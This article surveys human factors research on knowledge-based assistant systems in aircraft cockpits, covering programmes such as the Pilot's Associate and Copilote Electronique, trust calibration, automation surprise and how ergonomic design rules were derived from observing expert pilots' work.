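# Human factors design guidelines for knowledge-based assistant systems in aircraft cockpits

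## What is a knowledge-based cockpit assistant?

A knowledge-based cockpit assistant is an onboard computer system that assesses the flight situation, proposes plans, watches for errors and advises the crew, while the crew keeps authority over the flight. Research groups in the United States, France, Germany and Britain built prototypes from the mid-1980s through the 1990s. Most were for military aircraft, whose designers expected sensors and threats to produce more information than one or two people could sort through in time. Such systems are also called "electronic crewmembers", "associates" and, in recent proposals, "virtual co-pilots".

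A knowledge-based system is software that reasons from an explicit store of expert knowledge, such as rules, plans and procedures. People write that store, and others can read and correct it. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), places such systems among methods that solve problems "by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base".

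A single piece of that knowledge can be simple. In a workshop paper published in *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995), Davies of British Aerospace describes a British prototype that automates a calculation aircrew already do in their heads. The software works out what speed the aircraft needs to reach the next waypoint (a fixed point on the route) on time. If that speed is above the limit, the software warns the pilot. If not, it recalculates the fuel at the new speed and warns the pilot if the contingency reserve would fall below zero.

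A full assistant needs many such pieces, and writing them takes a lot of work. Miller and Riley of Honeywell, in the same Taylor and Reising volume, call this work perhaps the largest problem in developing an assistant. Encoding one new tactical plan took about a week before they built a tool that cut the time to about an hour.

### Autopilots, flight management systems and assistants

Aircraft had plenty of automation before anyone proposed an assistant. An autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold values that the pilot has selected, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009), explains that in heading mode the route stored elsewhere in the cockpit has no effect, and the aircraft holds its heading "until fuel starvation". The chapter also warns that if the pilot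 commands a climb steeper than the engines can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall.

A flight management system (FMS) is one level higher. It stores the route, calculates the path along it and steers the aircraft from waypoint to waypoint through the autopilot. It gets data from air-pressure sensors and navigation equipment, but the pilot enters and revises the flight plan through a control and display unit, according to a *Turbine Pilot* article for members of AOPA, the American pilots' association. If the destination runway closes, the FMS keeps calculating a path to it until somebody enters a different runway.

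Gerlach and Onken, two engineers at the German armed forces' university in Munich, write in their paper for Taylor and Reising that, as a result, pilots have to collect the data, judge the situation, and then enter the result into the machine through a difficult interface. These systems lack situation assessment, which means working out what the current flight data mean for the goals of the flight. For example, if the data show that a runway is closed for two hours, the assessment might be that the flight will run short of fuel before the runway reopens.

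### The functional loop

Most designs have a similar structure. Joubert and colleagues, the French team whose project paper appears in Taylor and Reising, adopted a six-function scheme: monitoring, diagnosis, plan generation, plan selection, plan execution and coordination. Lenz and Onken (2000), in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, describe much the same loop for a German system, modelled on human cognition.

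Suppose an airliner is forty minutes from its destination when another aircraft bursts a tyre while landing there and blocks the only runway for two hours. When the airliner arrives, it will have enough fuel to circle for fifty minutes before it must divert to another airport.

**Monitoring** compares incoming data, including position, fuel, weather, the state of the aircraft's systems, and messages from the ground, with what the current plan assumed. On most passes through the loop, nothing deviates and the plan continues. This time, a notice of the runway closure contradicts the plan.

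**Diagnosis** assesses that deviation from the expected situation against the goals of the flight. Lenz and Onken emphasize this step because a deviation matters only in relation to a goal, and the goals in the software must match the crew's. With fifty minutes of spare fuel, for example, the aircraft cannot wait out a two-hour closure. Diagnosis can also identify an opportunity, such as a newly available shorter route.

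**Plan generation** then produces alternatives, each with a route, an arrival time and a fuel figure. For a diversion (landing somewhere other than the planned destination because the flight cannot reach it), the inputs are fairly standard. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a diversion aid that lists the surrounding airports with their runways, weather, operational restrictions, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival.

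**Plan selection** ranks the alternatives. One version of Zhang and colleagues' aid recommends up to three airports and marks in yellow or red any criterion that an airport barely meets or fails. Pilots can edit the criteria, such as the minimum fuel on arrival. The ranking is only a proposal because the pilots are responsible for choosing the alternate airport.

**Plan execution** starts once the crew has accepted a plan. The new route becomes the reference for the next pass through the loop, because it implies which headings, speeds and crew actions to expect. If the pilots then turn off the route, they may have made a mistake or they may be avoiding a thunderstorm. Telling the two apart requires intent recognition, inferring from a pilot's actions which plan the pilot is following. In Lenz and Onken's system, the software warns the crew of an error and suggests a correction, but if it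 recognises the pilot's intent, it changes its own plan without the pilot having to type anything in.

**Coordination** controls when and in what form messages reach the crew, and passes the crew's objectives and constraints back to the other functions. If the captain reports that a passenger needs a hospital, plan generation runs again with that new constraint. The parts of the software also need coordination among themselves, because they have to work from the same plan.

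Crews already follow a similar loop. Many airlines train pilots in a decision method called FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). Its steps match the machine's functions fairly well, but the timing differs. Zhang and colleagues stress that pilots monitor the surrounding airports and keep a plan B ready throughout a normal flight, rather than waiting for a runway closure to start thinking about a diversion. If an assistant produces output only in an emergency, that output therefore arrives after the pilots have begun working on the decision.

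### Three levels of behaviour

In 1983 the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen divided skilled work into three levels, and many designers used them to describe which parts of a pilot's job a machine covered. Skill-based behaviour is practised and mostly automatic, like holding a steady turn by hand. Rule-based behaviour means recognising a familiar situation and applying the matching procedure, as a crew does when it breaks off a landing and follows the published missed approach. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of the aircraft, the weather and the purpose of the flight when no existing procedure fits.

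According to Lenz and Onken, older automation took over nearly all of the skill-based level and part of the rule-based level, but at the knowledge-based level it offered only planning calculations. Gerlach and Onken blame this imbalance on engineers' practice of automating whatever was technically feasible and leaving the rest to the pilots.

Xu (2021), in *User Centered Design (VII)*, a review of cockpit automation, argues that pilots of older aircraft worked mainly at the skill-based level, with some rule-based and a little knowledge-based behaviour. Automation reversed these proportions. The pilot now supervises equipment and has to understand it well enough to step in when something unplanned happens.

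"Knowledge-based" has two meanings here. Knowledge-based *behaviour* is what a person does when no known rule applies, while a knowledge-based *system* is software that works from knowledge somebody has written down, very often as rules. Lenz and Onken say that an assistant covers all three levels of behaviour completely. That is hard to reconcile with Gerlach and Onken's concession a few years earlier that a computer analyses a situation by fixed strategies, which may fail in unforeseen circumstances that a human pilot could still master. Knowledge-based behaviour matters most in those circumstances. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that an assistant can do much of the diagnosis and planning the pilot used to do alone, in the kinds of situation its designers anticipated.

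### Workload, situation awareness and trust calibration

Three terms from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, come up whenever somebody judges an assistant.

*Workload* is how much of a pilot's mental capacity the current tasks take up. Automation can shift workload without reducing it. In the typical case Xu describes, air traffic control changes the approach shortly before landing, and the crew must either reprogram the flight computer at the busiest moment of the flight or give up the automation and fly with less help.

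*Situation awareness* is the pilot's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next, including what the automation is doing. Pilots who lose this awareness may be unable to tell why the equipment has switched modes, an experience researchers call "automation surprise".

*Trust calibration* is the match between how far a pilot relies on a system and how reliable it is. A pilot can rely on the assistant too much, for example by accepting the first airport on its list even though the airport's weather report is hours old, or too little, for example by dismissing a sound proposal without reading it. Zhang and colleagues call these errors overreliance and underreliance, and note that either can make a human and machine together perform worse than one of them alone.

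Xu cites a pooled analysis of 18 automation studies in which higher levels of automation raised performance and lowered workload but reduced situation awareness and manual skill. An assistant that makes the flight easier may therefore leave the crew less ready to take over.

### The programmes

The first large effort was the Pilot's Associate, which began in 1985. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the US Air Force ran it jointly, partly to help fighter pilots. According to *The Pilot's Associate* (1987), it was also meant to give DARPA a demanding application for its work on speech processing, knowledge-based systems and parallel computing. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe five cooperating parts. One assessed the outside world, another assessed the aircraft's own systems, a third planned tactics, a fourth planned the mission, and the fifth was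 the interface to the pilot.

France followed in 1986 with Copilote Electronique, which the defence procurement agency DGA started in order to put knowledge-based systems into combat aircraft by about 2010. In 1994 the project began a three-year phase to demonstrate an assistant for the Rafale fighter in a ground simulation. Five companies built the software, and the aerospace medicine institute IMASSA wrote ergonomic rules for them on how an assistant must behave to fit the way pilots work. The rules were meant to prevent the problems that had made similar systems fail in industry.

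Britain's Mission Management Aid was a five-year programme that industry and the Ministry of Defence set up in 1988 for single-seat attack aircraft. It got as far as a workstation simulation. When fuel ran low, the software found an alternate airfield within range or offered a route to a tanker aircraft.

German work on cockpit assistants began in civil aviation. Gerlach, Onken and their colleagues in Munich developed the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY) with the manufacturer DASA-Dornier for flights under instrument rules. In June 1994 they tested it for eleven hours in a real aircraft, in the traffic around Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hannover. Its successor, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), added support for military transport crews flying at low level through hostile territory, and first flew in March 2000.

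Many assistants of 2025 and 2026 use machine learning, meaning algorithms whose performance improves as they process more data, instead of knowledge that people write down rule by rule. *AviationLMM* (2026) proposes one trained model that would combine aircraft data, flight plans and the crew's radio conversations to warn of risks and give spoken advice. The guidance that EASA released for consultation in 2025 also covers data-driven systems, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* lists its two categories as AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming.

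Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, could also serve as cockpit assistants. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them as the pilot monitoring, the crew member who watches the instruments and operates the aircraft's systems while the other pilot flies. The models had to handle simulated emergencies in two types of light aircraft without a checklist. The best model completed the whole procedure safely in 72.6% of its runs. Models sometimes left out a step they had performed in another run of the same task, and engineers have no written rule to look up and correct when this happens.

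## Why do assistants that work in the laboratory fail in the cockpit?

In a laboratory, an evaluator can take as long as needed to decide whether an assistant's proposal is correct. A pilot has to use the same proposal while flying, sometimes within seconds. Even a correct proposal can fail if it comes too late, is hard to follow, or comes from a system the pilot no longer trusts. Much of the evidence for this comes from how people used other kinds of automation because, as Miller and Riley pointed out in 1994, no assistant had yet seen enough use to serve as a test case.

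### Advice that comes too late

According to Joubert and colleagues, pilots plan ahead, whereas engineers tend to design assistance that reacts. Reactive advice adds work for a pilot who already has a backup plan, because the pilot must either compare the advice with that plan or decide to ignore it.

Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this in a simulator with 32 airline pilots, in four groups of eight. The first group had a plain table of nearby airports. The second also got recommendations once an emergency began. The third had coloured hints throughout the flight that marked possible problems at each airport, but got no recommendations. The fourth had the hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

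In one scenario a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland. Pilots with both kinds of help chose an airport 82 seconds faster, on average, than pilots with recommendations alone, though with eight pilots in each group this difference is only suggestive (p = 0.073). Many of the pilots with both kinds of help had already settled on Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation just confirmed their plan. The pilots with recommendations alone had to check the advice first, and they were no faster than those with the plain table.

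Recommendations did save time after an engine failure, when pilots compared several airports in detail. All three groups with software support were 85 to 119 seconds faster than the group with the plain table. Late advice seems to be a problem mainly when the pilot already has an answer.

### Plans that are optimal but hard to follow

Even a plan that arrives on time can take too long to understand. Deblon, Guengant and colleagues (1990) discussed this problem in *Advances in Navigation Support Systems Based on Operational Pilot's Heuristics*, while designing a navigation aid for the planned Copilote Electronique. They noted that people under time pressure favour the short term and solve a problem by looking at one or two important factors. A computer can weigh many factors over the whole mission, so its best plan may depend on one the pilot is not considering.

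Suppose the software proposes an immediate left turn towards a ridge because this saves fuel that the aircraft will need half an hour later. The pilot, who is worried about a radar site ahead, sees only a turn towards high ground. He has to work out the reason before accepting it, and meanwhile the aircraft flies past the turning point. A slightly worse route that he understood at once would have been more useful.

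For this reason, Deblon and colleagues advised against showing pilots, in the short term, reasoning that is optimal in the long term but takes them time to recognise as optimal. They accepted using the computer's power for long-term planning, as long as the pilot could grasp the result quickly.

Pilots may need to check even simple figures. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 17 of the 32 pilots wondered what the software had taken into account, such as whether the flying time to an airport included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. One pilot predicted that somebody who wanted to question the computer and also use everything it offered would "need ages to figure it all out".

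### Surprising behaviour

*Beware of Agents when Flying Aircraft* (Javaux, Masson and De Keyser, 1994) explains automation surprises by sorting automated equipment according to how hard it is to predict. A *function*, such as the switch for the seat-belt sign, has one effect, which depends only on the conditions when the pilot uses it. A *functional pattern*, such as lowering the landing gear, runs through a sequence, but the starting conditions still determine what happens. An *agent*, such as a flight management system, also runs through a sequence, but conditions that arise along the way change what it does.

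The pilot needs to know what an agent is doing, what it is reacting to and what it will do next. Javaux and colleagues argue that designers have sometimes given agents the controls and displays of simple functions. The automation can then change mode without a command from the pilot, and a small indicator may be the only sign. The pilot keeps acting as if the old mode were still active until the aircraft does something unexpected, and then has to stop and work out why. Pilots respond with unofficial tricks to override or "hijack" the automation, and their workload rises.

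By this definition a knowledge-based assistant is an agent, and it reacts to many more conditions than an autopilot does. Javaux and colleagues also blame surprises on automation that has no representation of what the pilots intend. Intent recognition is meant to fix that, but it can also surprise pilots, because software that infers the wrong intention will change its plan for a reason they cannot see.

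### From supervising back to flying

When a machine takes over part of a complex task, the operator checks it only from time to time. According to Deblon and colleagues, the operator very soon becomes a supervisor, and returning to active control "may take several seconds". In their example of a combat aircraft flying at 600 knots, 200 feet above the ground, those seconds may decide whether the pilot lives.

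At 600 knots, the aircraft covers about 309 metres every second. If the pilot needs three seconds to take over, it travels about 926 metres before the pilot does anything. If it is flying level at 200 feet (61 metres) and the ground ahead rises one metre in every fifteen, it will hit the ground at about the end of those three seconds.

Certification rules also depend on an assumption about this delay. The US rule for automatic flight guidance on large aircraft, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, forbids hazardous deviations from the flight path after a malfunction, assuming the pilot begins to correct "within a reasonable period of time". It does not specify that period in seconds. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the resulting safety recommendations, and GAMA (2023) lists pilot response time among the twelve topics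 that came out of the review.

An airliner accident in 1985 shows how hard it can be for pilots to take over from automation, even with plenty of altitude. The automation was an autopilot, not a knowledge-based assistant.

A China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when the outermost engine on its right wing failed to speed up with the others and then stopped. The engines on the left now pushed harder than those on the right, which turned and rolled the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left until it reached the limit of its authority. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorder in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986):

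| Time | Event | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Engine fails to speed up | About centred | About level |
| 10:12:42 | Engine stops | About 7° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | Autopilot reaches its limit | 22.9° left | About 3° left |
| 10:14:33 | Aircraft is rolling right | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | Captain disconnects the autopilot | 20° left | 64° right |

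For those 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain watched the engineer's attempts to fix the engine and then the falling airspeed. His hands were off the wheel, and he did not regularly check its angle. When he took over, the aircraft was already rolling onto its side, and he became disoriented. The aircraft fell to about 9,500 feet before he recovered it. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

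The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Javaux and colleagues instead blame a design in which automatic systems acted on their own without giving the pilots adequate feedback.

The NTSB's account supports both views. The captain did not disconnect the autopilot when the engine first failed, although he had been trained to. But the investigators wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and that apart from the airspeed, only the angle of the wheel showed the situation getting worse. A warning that the autopilot was close to its limit would have given the captain a reason to act at least a minute earlier. Designers can add such a warning rather than rely on every captain to look at the wheel.

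### Loss of skill

Pilots keep a skill by using it. If automation handles every normal situation, they get less of the practice they need for abnormal ones, when they have to take over. Skill loss therefore makes the takeover problem worse, because a pilot who returns to the task late is also out of practice.

Deblon and colleagues also object to heavy automation in air combat, which rewards exceptional pilots. Such automation makes performance more uniform, so it reduces the chance of an exceptional result as well as the risk of a poor one.

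Bender (2025) still lists the loss of manual flying skill among the possible results of over-reliance on autopilots and flight management systems. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), from the European and international pilots' associations, calls for training that preserves core pilot competencies as AI enters the cockpit.

If an assistant does part of the diagnosis and planning, pilots may get less practice at judging a situation for themselves, and that skill could fade too. A simulator session of an hour or two cannot detect this loss, which happens over months or years of use.

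### Too much or too little reliance

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation *misuse* and underreliance *disuse*, and researchers still use these terms. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers have not considered how rarely the problem an alarm is meant to detect occurs.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of fault-free flights. If testers insert a fault into half of their laboratory runs, 99% of the alarms will be correct. If the fault occurs on one flight in a thousand in service, the detector will give 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 flights, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. Pilots will learn to ignore it, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same as in the laboratory.

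Before that paper, Riley had run four experiments on when people choose to use automation. Participants played a simple computer game with two simultaneous tasks, and could hand one of them to an automatic system at any time. Riley varied the automation's reliability, the workload, the complexity of the task and the penalty for an error. The best scorer in each condition won a cash prize, which gave people a reason to switch the automation off when it stopped helping.

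The first two experiments used university students. The first varied workload, uncertainty and reliability. The second varied what the students knew in advance about the automation, and showed that trust in the automation and uncertainty about whether it was working had separate effects. The third repeated the first with airline pilots, and the fourth made the consequences of errors more serious for pilots.

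Workload made no difference to reliance in any of the four, although some designers expect busy pilots to hand work to an assistant. Reliability and task complexity had large effects on reliance.

Students preferred manual control and quickly stopped using the automation when it failed, whereas more than a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the periods of failure. Pilots relied on it less when errors had worse consequences, but only after the second failure. Individuals varied widely, and most seemed to follow simple strategies based on a few factors, which differed from person to person.

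The experiments used a computer game, which is very different from a cockpit, and they do not show why the pilots persisted. Perhaps the pilots expected a quick recovery after years of working with reliable equipment. Even so, designers cannot assume that professional training prevents misuse by pilots.

Zhang and colleagues' study supports that conclusion with a more realistic task. In their last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the software recommended Hanover. It did not account for other Hamburg-bound flights, which would also divert to Hanover and fill the airport. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information shown in the table. Even so, six of the eight pilots who had recommendations alone chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with one of the eight who had the plain table. The other two pilots in the recommendation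 group thought about the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

Hints misled some pilots as well. The software marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, and pilots found the colour hard to ignore even when they judged the runway safe. Four of the eight pilots given only hints made the Hanover mistake, as did three of the eight given both hints and recommendations. Only the group given recommendations alone differed reliably from the group given the plain table (p = 0.02), and the size of the effect is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

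A 2025 experiment produced both misuse and disuse of the same assistant. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues put 23 pilots in a simulated light aircraft at Telluride, a high mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day and at maximum weight. Eleven could question a language model, Claude 3 Opus, that had access to the aircraft's manuals. On the first flight, the engine was not giving full power and the right decision was to abandon the take-off, but all eleven pilots with the assistant took off and crashed.

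On the second flight, with a healthy engine, nine of the eleven no longer used the assistant. For the two who still did, the assistant recommended a flap setting that suits most training aircraft but not this one. The setting reduced the aircraft's performance, and both crashed. Yuan and colleagues also found that models made errors when general knowledge conflicted with the requirements of a specific aircraft.

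Five of the nine pilots who gave up on the assistant also crashed. Every pilot in the comparison group, who received short warnings without having to ask, reached a safe height on that flight. Claude 3 Opus is several generations old, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often a current model would give wrong advice. Many pilots also became frustrated by long answers and stopped asking after a few exchanges. This impatience would probably persist with newer models, since a more accurate model can still give long answers.

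### Are ergonomic faults the usual cause?

Joubert and colleagues wrote that knowledge-based systems usually failed because they did not follow ergonomic rules. If that were established, it would be a strong argument for writing such rules before writing any software. But they were discussing assistance for industrial processes, not aircraft, and they gave no count of failed systems or of the reasons for each failure. Their statement is an informed opinion, and they had a stake in it, since one of them worked at IMASSA, the institute that wrote the rules.

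The same paper describes several engineering causes. Developers had used rapid prototyping, collecting some expert knowledge, coding it, testing it with the experts and repeating the process until the experts had nothing to add. This quickly produced promising demonstrations, but without an overall design the software was hard to maintain and risky to integrate into an aircraft. Joubert and colleagues concluded that the method did not suit complex onboard systems, and the project replaced it with a more structured development cycle.

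Programmers could not safely use knowledge from interviews and questionnaires alone. Five companies, each with its own goals and methods, also risked building good modules that did not fit together.

Ergonomic and engineering causes are hard to count separately because one often leads to the other. The pilot gets late advice if the onboard computer is too slow, and contradictory advice if two companies' modules work from different plans. The same problem will be recorded as an ergonomic failure by someone who interviews the pilot and as an engineering failure by someone who inspects the software. Ergonomic rules can specify what the pilot needs, such as advice early enough to use, but the software still has to be fast and consistent enough to deliver it.

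Some assistants did not get far enough for pilots to reject them in flight. Britain's Mission Management Aid ran only on a workstation, and the ground simulation planned for the Copilote Electronique had no strict real-time limits. Such a simulation can test whether the advice is sound, but not whether an aircraft's own computers would produce it in time.

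## How are guidelines derived from the work pilots actually do?

The ergonomic rules of the Copilote Electronique came from work analysis, the study of what operators do and think on the job. The researchers picked one kind of mission, spent three years finding out how expert pilots flew it, and built a model of the pilot's thinking. Deblon and colleagues describe this work, part of an eight-year research programme that began in 1984. The rules came later, and Joubert and colleagues credit them to a 1990 document whose lead author, Amalberti, had also worked on the field study.

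### The mission and the field study

The mission was a flight at very low altitude over hostile territory in a Mirage F1CR, a single-seat reconnaissance aircraft. The pilot had to pass over a target at an exact time to photograph or attack it, and then fly home, still at low altitude.

The pilot does much of his thinking before take-off. The mission order gives him the target's coordinates, the time he must be there, the known threats and the position of the front lines. He chooses his approach to the target, works out the route, and sets times for crossing the lines, which he must keep to strictly. He also imagines what might go wrong. At 600 knots and 200 feet he will have little chance to make a new plan, so in flight he mostly tries to keep events close to the original one, and his main problem is arriving on time.

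The team interviewed expert pilots and analysed what they did in a simulator and on a real mission. In an interview, pilots can explain their reasons, but only for actions they remember. In a simulator, researchers can stage the same failure for several pilots, but nobody is in danger. A real flight involves danger, but researchers can't control what happens. At the same time, the team studied other pilots to fill gaps, identify different styles of flying and test the model.

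Deblon and colleagues do not report how many pilots took part or how the researchers turned recordings and notes into a model, so readers largely have to trust that the model fits the pilots.

### Plan, schema and script

In the model, an expert's knowledge of a mission has a *plan* at the top, the abstract order of stages to the target and back. For each stage, the pilot has a *schema*, a packet of knowledge for reaching one sub-goal.

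A schema has two parts. The *script* is the list of things to do. The *notional content*, as Deblon and colleagues call it, is what the pilot knows about the script: what it is for, how to tell whether it has worked, what must be true before it starts, and which incidents are likely.

In a schema for one leg of the route, the stretch between two waypoints, the script might be to turn onto the heading, check the navigation, look for a bridge and check the fuel near the end. The notional content would include the time the aircraft should reach the bridge and the minimum fuel it should have by then. It would also include the possibility that the inertial navigation system has drifted, which the pilot can detect by comparing the radar image with his chart.

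The researchers also recorded how the actions in a script fit together. Checking the navigation on the head-up display takes three small steps, which the pilot can do in any order and restart if a radio call interrupts him. Switching the radar to another mode takes two actions, and he must complete both in a fixed order. Scripts also include periods of waiting, which the team considered useful because a pilot with no free time cannot easily react to something unexpected.

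The pilot prepares only the next schema in this detail, since events may change the later ones before he gets to them.

### A pilot who speeds up

Deblon and colleagues illustrate the model with an example based on real observations. Early in the mission, an enemy unexpectedly threatens the pilot, and he accelerates. Suppose the leg is 40 nautical miles long and he flies it at 600 knots instead of the planned 480. It then takes four minutes instead of five.

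The pilot has lost a minute he had planned to use for several checks, so he adjusts the schema in progress by skipping some of them, including the fuel check. Because the next leg depends on the skipped checks, he moves them to the start of that leg and rearranges or drops less urgent tasks to make room.

The pilot is also going to be a minute early. Normally he could slow down, but he does not want to with an enemy nearby, so he turns away from his route to make it longer. At 600 knots he covers 10 nautical miles in a minute, so he has to add that distance. The detour changes the headings and fuel figures in the rest of the plan. It also makes the postponed fuel check more urgent, since flying faster and flying further both use more fuel.

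An ordinary navigation computer would notice that the aircraft was early and might advise the pilot to slow down. The arithmetic would be right and the advice dangerous. To help him, an assistant would need to know a good deal more:

| What the pilot adapts | What he does | What an assistant would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| The schema in progress | Accelerates and skips checks | How long each check takes, which checks can wait, and which actions it must not interrupt |
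| The schemas that follow | Moves the skipped checks to the next leg | Which checks are outstanding, what the next leg requires, and how much spare time it has |
| The whole plan | Lengthens the route | Which times are fixed, why he sped up, whether the threat is still there, and what the detour costs in fuel |

The team built software along these lines, with one part to run the current script, another to track time and a third to handle incidents. When an incident came up, the software tried to fit the response into the current leg. If it didn't fit, the software moved the task to the next leg, and it changed the plan only when the problem was too big for that. To reflect a human limit, the model pilot could do at most two tasks at once. In 1989 the software could adapt the original plan but not yet replace it with a new one.

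### From observation to rule

Designers need more than a model of how pilots work to decide what to build. Two of the nine rules that IMASSA gave the companies show what else they need. Joubert and colleagues summarize the rules without giving the observations behind each one, so the reasoning below is a reconstruction from the field study.

One rule is that pilots anticipate events and need help doing so. It is based on fairly solid observations that pilots imagine mishaps before the flight, keep the next schema ready, and act early when they expect things to get worse. Zhang and colleagues found a similar habit in airline pilots decades later.

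Deriving the rule from the observation that these pilots anticipate takes two more steps. The researchers had to believe that these pilots succeed because they anticipate, though they report no comparison between pilots who anticipate a lot and pilots who anticipate less. They also had to decide that a machine should support this habit rather than make it unnecessary.

Deblon and colleagues reject the idea that the computer should wait for trouble and then do the planning. They had already decided that the person in the cockpit should be a decision maker and not a monitor, and a decision maker has to stay ahead of events. That reason does not come from watching pilots. An engineer could accept every observation and still reason that if a person cannot make a new plan at 200 feet and a computer can, perhaps the computer should make it. Designers have reasoned this way since 1951, when the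 psychologist Paul Fitts listed what humans and machines each do better. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide from a European research project, describes the approach and its critics.

The other rule is that a designer should not pursue the optimal answer if the pilot has no time to understand it, because pilots' own decisions are often a compromise between the ideal response and the mental effort of finding it. In the model, a pilot under time pressure spends less time replanning, takes a simple solution, and deals with its shortcomings once the pressure has passed.

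This rule rests partly on general psychology. Deblon and colleagues call it "well known" that people do not reason optimally over the longer term. Here too, somebody has to judge whether the compromise is a skill worth supporting or a limitation that a machine should overcome. For Deblon and colleagues, the answer depends on the time available, and they leave optimising to the computer only in long-term planning.

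The rule also leaves designers to decide how much quality to give up to make a plan easier to understand. If a route makes sense at a glance, burning 2% more fuel is probably acceptable, but passing closer to a missile site may not be. The rule also doesn't specify how many seconds are enough to understand a plan.

Other researchers studying the same profession could therefore derive different rules. *Decision support in fighter aircraft* (Svenmarck and Dekker, 2003) compares the Copilote Electronique with the American Pilot's Associate. Both programmes moved from traditional expert systems towards models of the pilot's thinking. Svenmarck and Dekker attribute most of the remaining differences to each programme's assumptions about what pilot expertise is. Those assumptions affected how the researchers analysed pilots' work and what kind of support they chose.

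### Why the team modelled one expert

Deblon and colleagues found that expert pilots sometimes use opposite tactics. When a radar site appears ahead, for example, one expert might turn away early while another descends and continues behind a ridge. Both tactics may be good, but software that had learned from both experts might turn away one time and descend the next, in situations that look the same to the pilot.

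The team therefore used a single expert's style. A pilot who would have acted differently can still learn to predict what the software will do. This matters most when he has to take over quickly, because he can work out what the software's actions were meant to achieve.

Basing the software on one expert makes it consistent, but it also reproduces his weaknesses along with his strengths, and the paper does not explain how the team chose him. A predictable assistant may also be unhelpful. A pilot who prefers to hide behind the ridge may know that the software will suggest turning away, and find the suggestion useless every time.

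The later work did not solve this problem. According to Joubert and colleagues, IMASSA's research with Mirage F1 reconnaissance pilots found that different kinds of pilot behaved differently, and that their specialised training influenced their reflexes as well as their planning. Under the nine rules, assistance should be both consistent and adapted to each pilot's skills.

### Why interviews were not enough

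Joubert and colleagues warned against relying on questionnaires and interviews alone, based on their own development work and exchanges with Lockheed's Pilot's Associate team. They recommended using interviews for a first version, which pilots would then test and correct extensively in a simulator.

They do not say what the interviews missed, but the field study suggests an answer. A pilot asked how he checks his navigation can probably name the three checks. The software also needs information on how long the checks take, whether he can stop halfway, and what he drops when he has half the usual time. Few people could supply that accurately from memory, especially for actions they perform without thinking.

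Testing the software in a simulator also reveals gaps in the knowledge collected from pilots. For example, a pilot may say that he checks fuel at the end of every leg, and everyone may agree. When the software then interrupts him for a fuel check while he is avoiding a missile, he objects at once, and the team learns about an exception nobody had thought to mention.

Interviews are still a good way to learn what bothers pilots, and they can reveal errors that an observer might rarely see. For *ATCion*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with 20.5 hours of interviews with seven pilots about radio communication with air traffic control. One pilot described how someone who expects permission to cross a runway can correctly read back an instruction to hold short, then cross anyway out of habit.

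Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, then agreed on a shared set of themes. The needs they identified included less reliance on memory and fewer misunderstandings. Seven experts then helped design 30 icons for common instructions, five rated the icons, and twelve pilots tried them in a virtual-reality flight simulator. The icons made the pilots' readbacks more accurate and reduced their memory load, particularly for longer messages, without making their flying worse.

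*ATCion* is a display aid and does not reason about the flight, but its development followed much the same order of work that Joubert and colleagues recommended. The seven pilots interviewed had an average of only 72 hours in command of an aircraft, whereas the French team wanted to model experts. Interviewing such pilots may suit an aid for private pilots who often fly alone, but it would be a weak basis for rules about combat flying.

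### Rules from cases of misplaced trust

Another way to derive guidelines is to give pilots a working assistant and study cases where they use it badly. Donnot, Hauret and colleagues did this at the French Air Warfare Center with a route-planning aid called PathOptim (*Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, 2022).

Four experienced Mirage 2000 pilots flew a simulated mission much like the one in the 1980s study. They had to cross hostile territory, bomb a target on time and return, all without being detected or climbing above 10,000 feet. PathOptim offered up to three kinds of route. Green routes stayed out of enemy missile range as far as possible, red routes were the fastest, and amber routes were a compromise.

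During the flight, missile sites appeared and disappeared. Each time, the pilot was supposed to refresh PathOptim, choose a route and follow it. One threat, soldiers with rocket launchers, served as a control. The pilots knew beforehand that PathOptim could not take it into account.

Donnot and colleagues cared more about pilots' actions than their feelings, so they inferred trust from behaviour. Using PathOptim when it could help counted as trust. A pilot who refreshed it and then ignored the routes showed what they called defiance, and one who neither refreshed it nor followed a route showed distrust. Both were under-trust. Over-trust meant failing to refresh when a new route was needed, or asking for a route around the soldiers.

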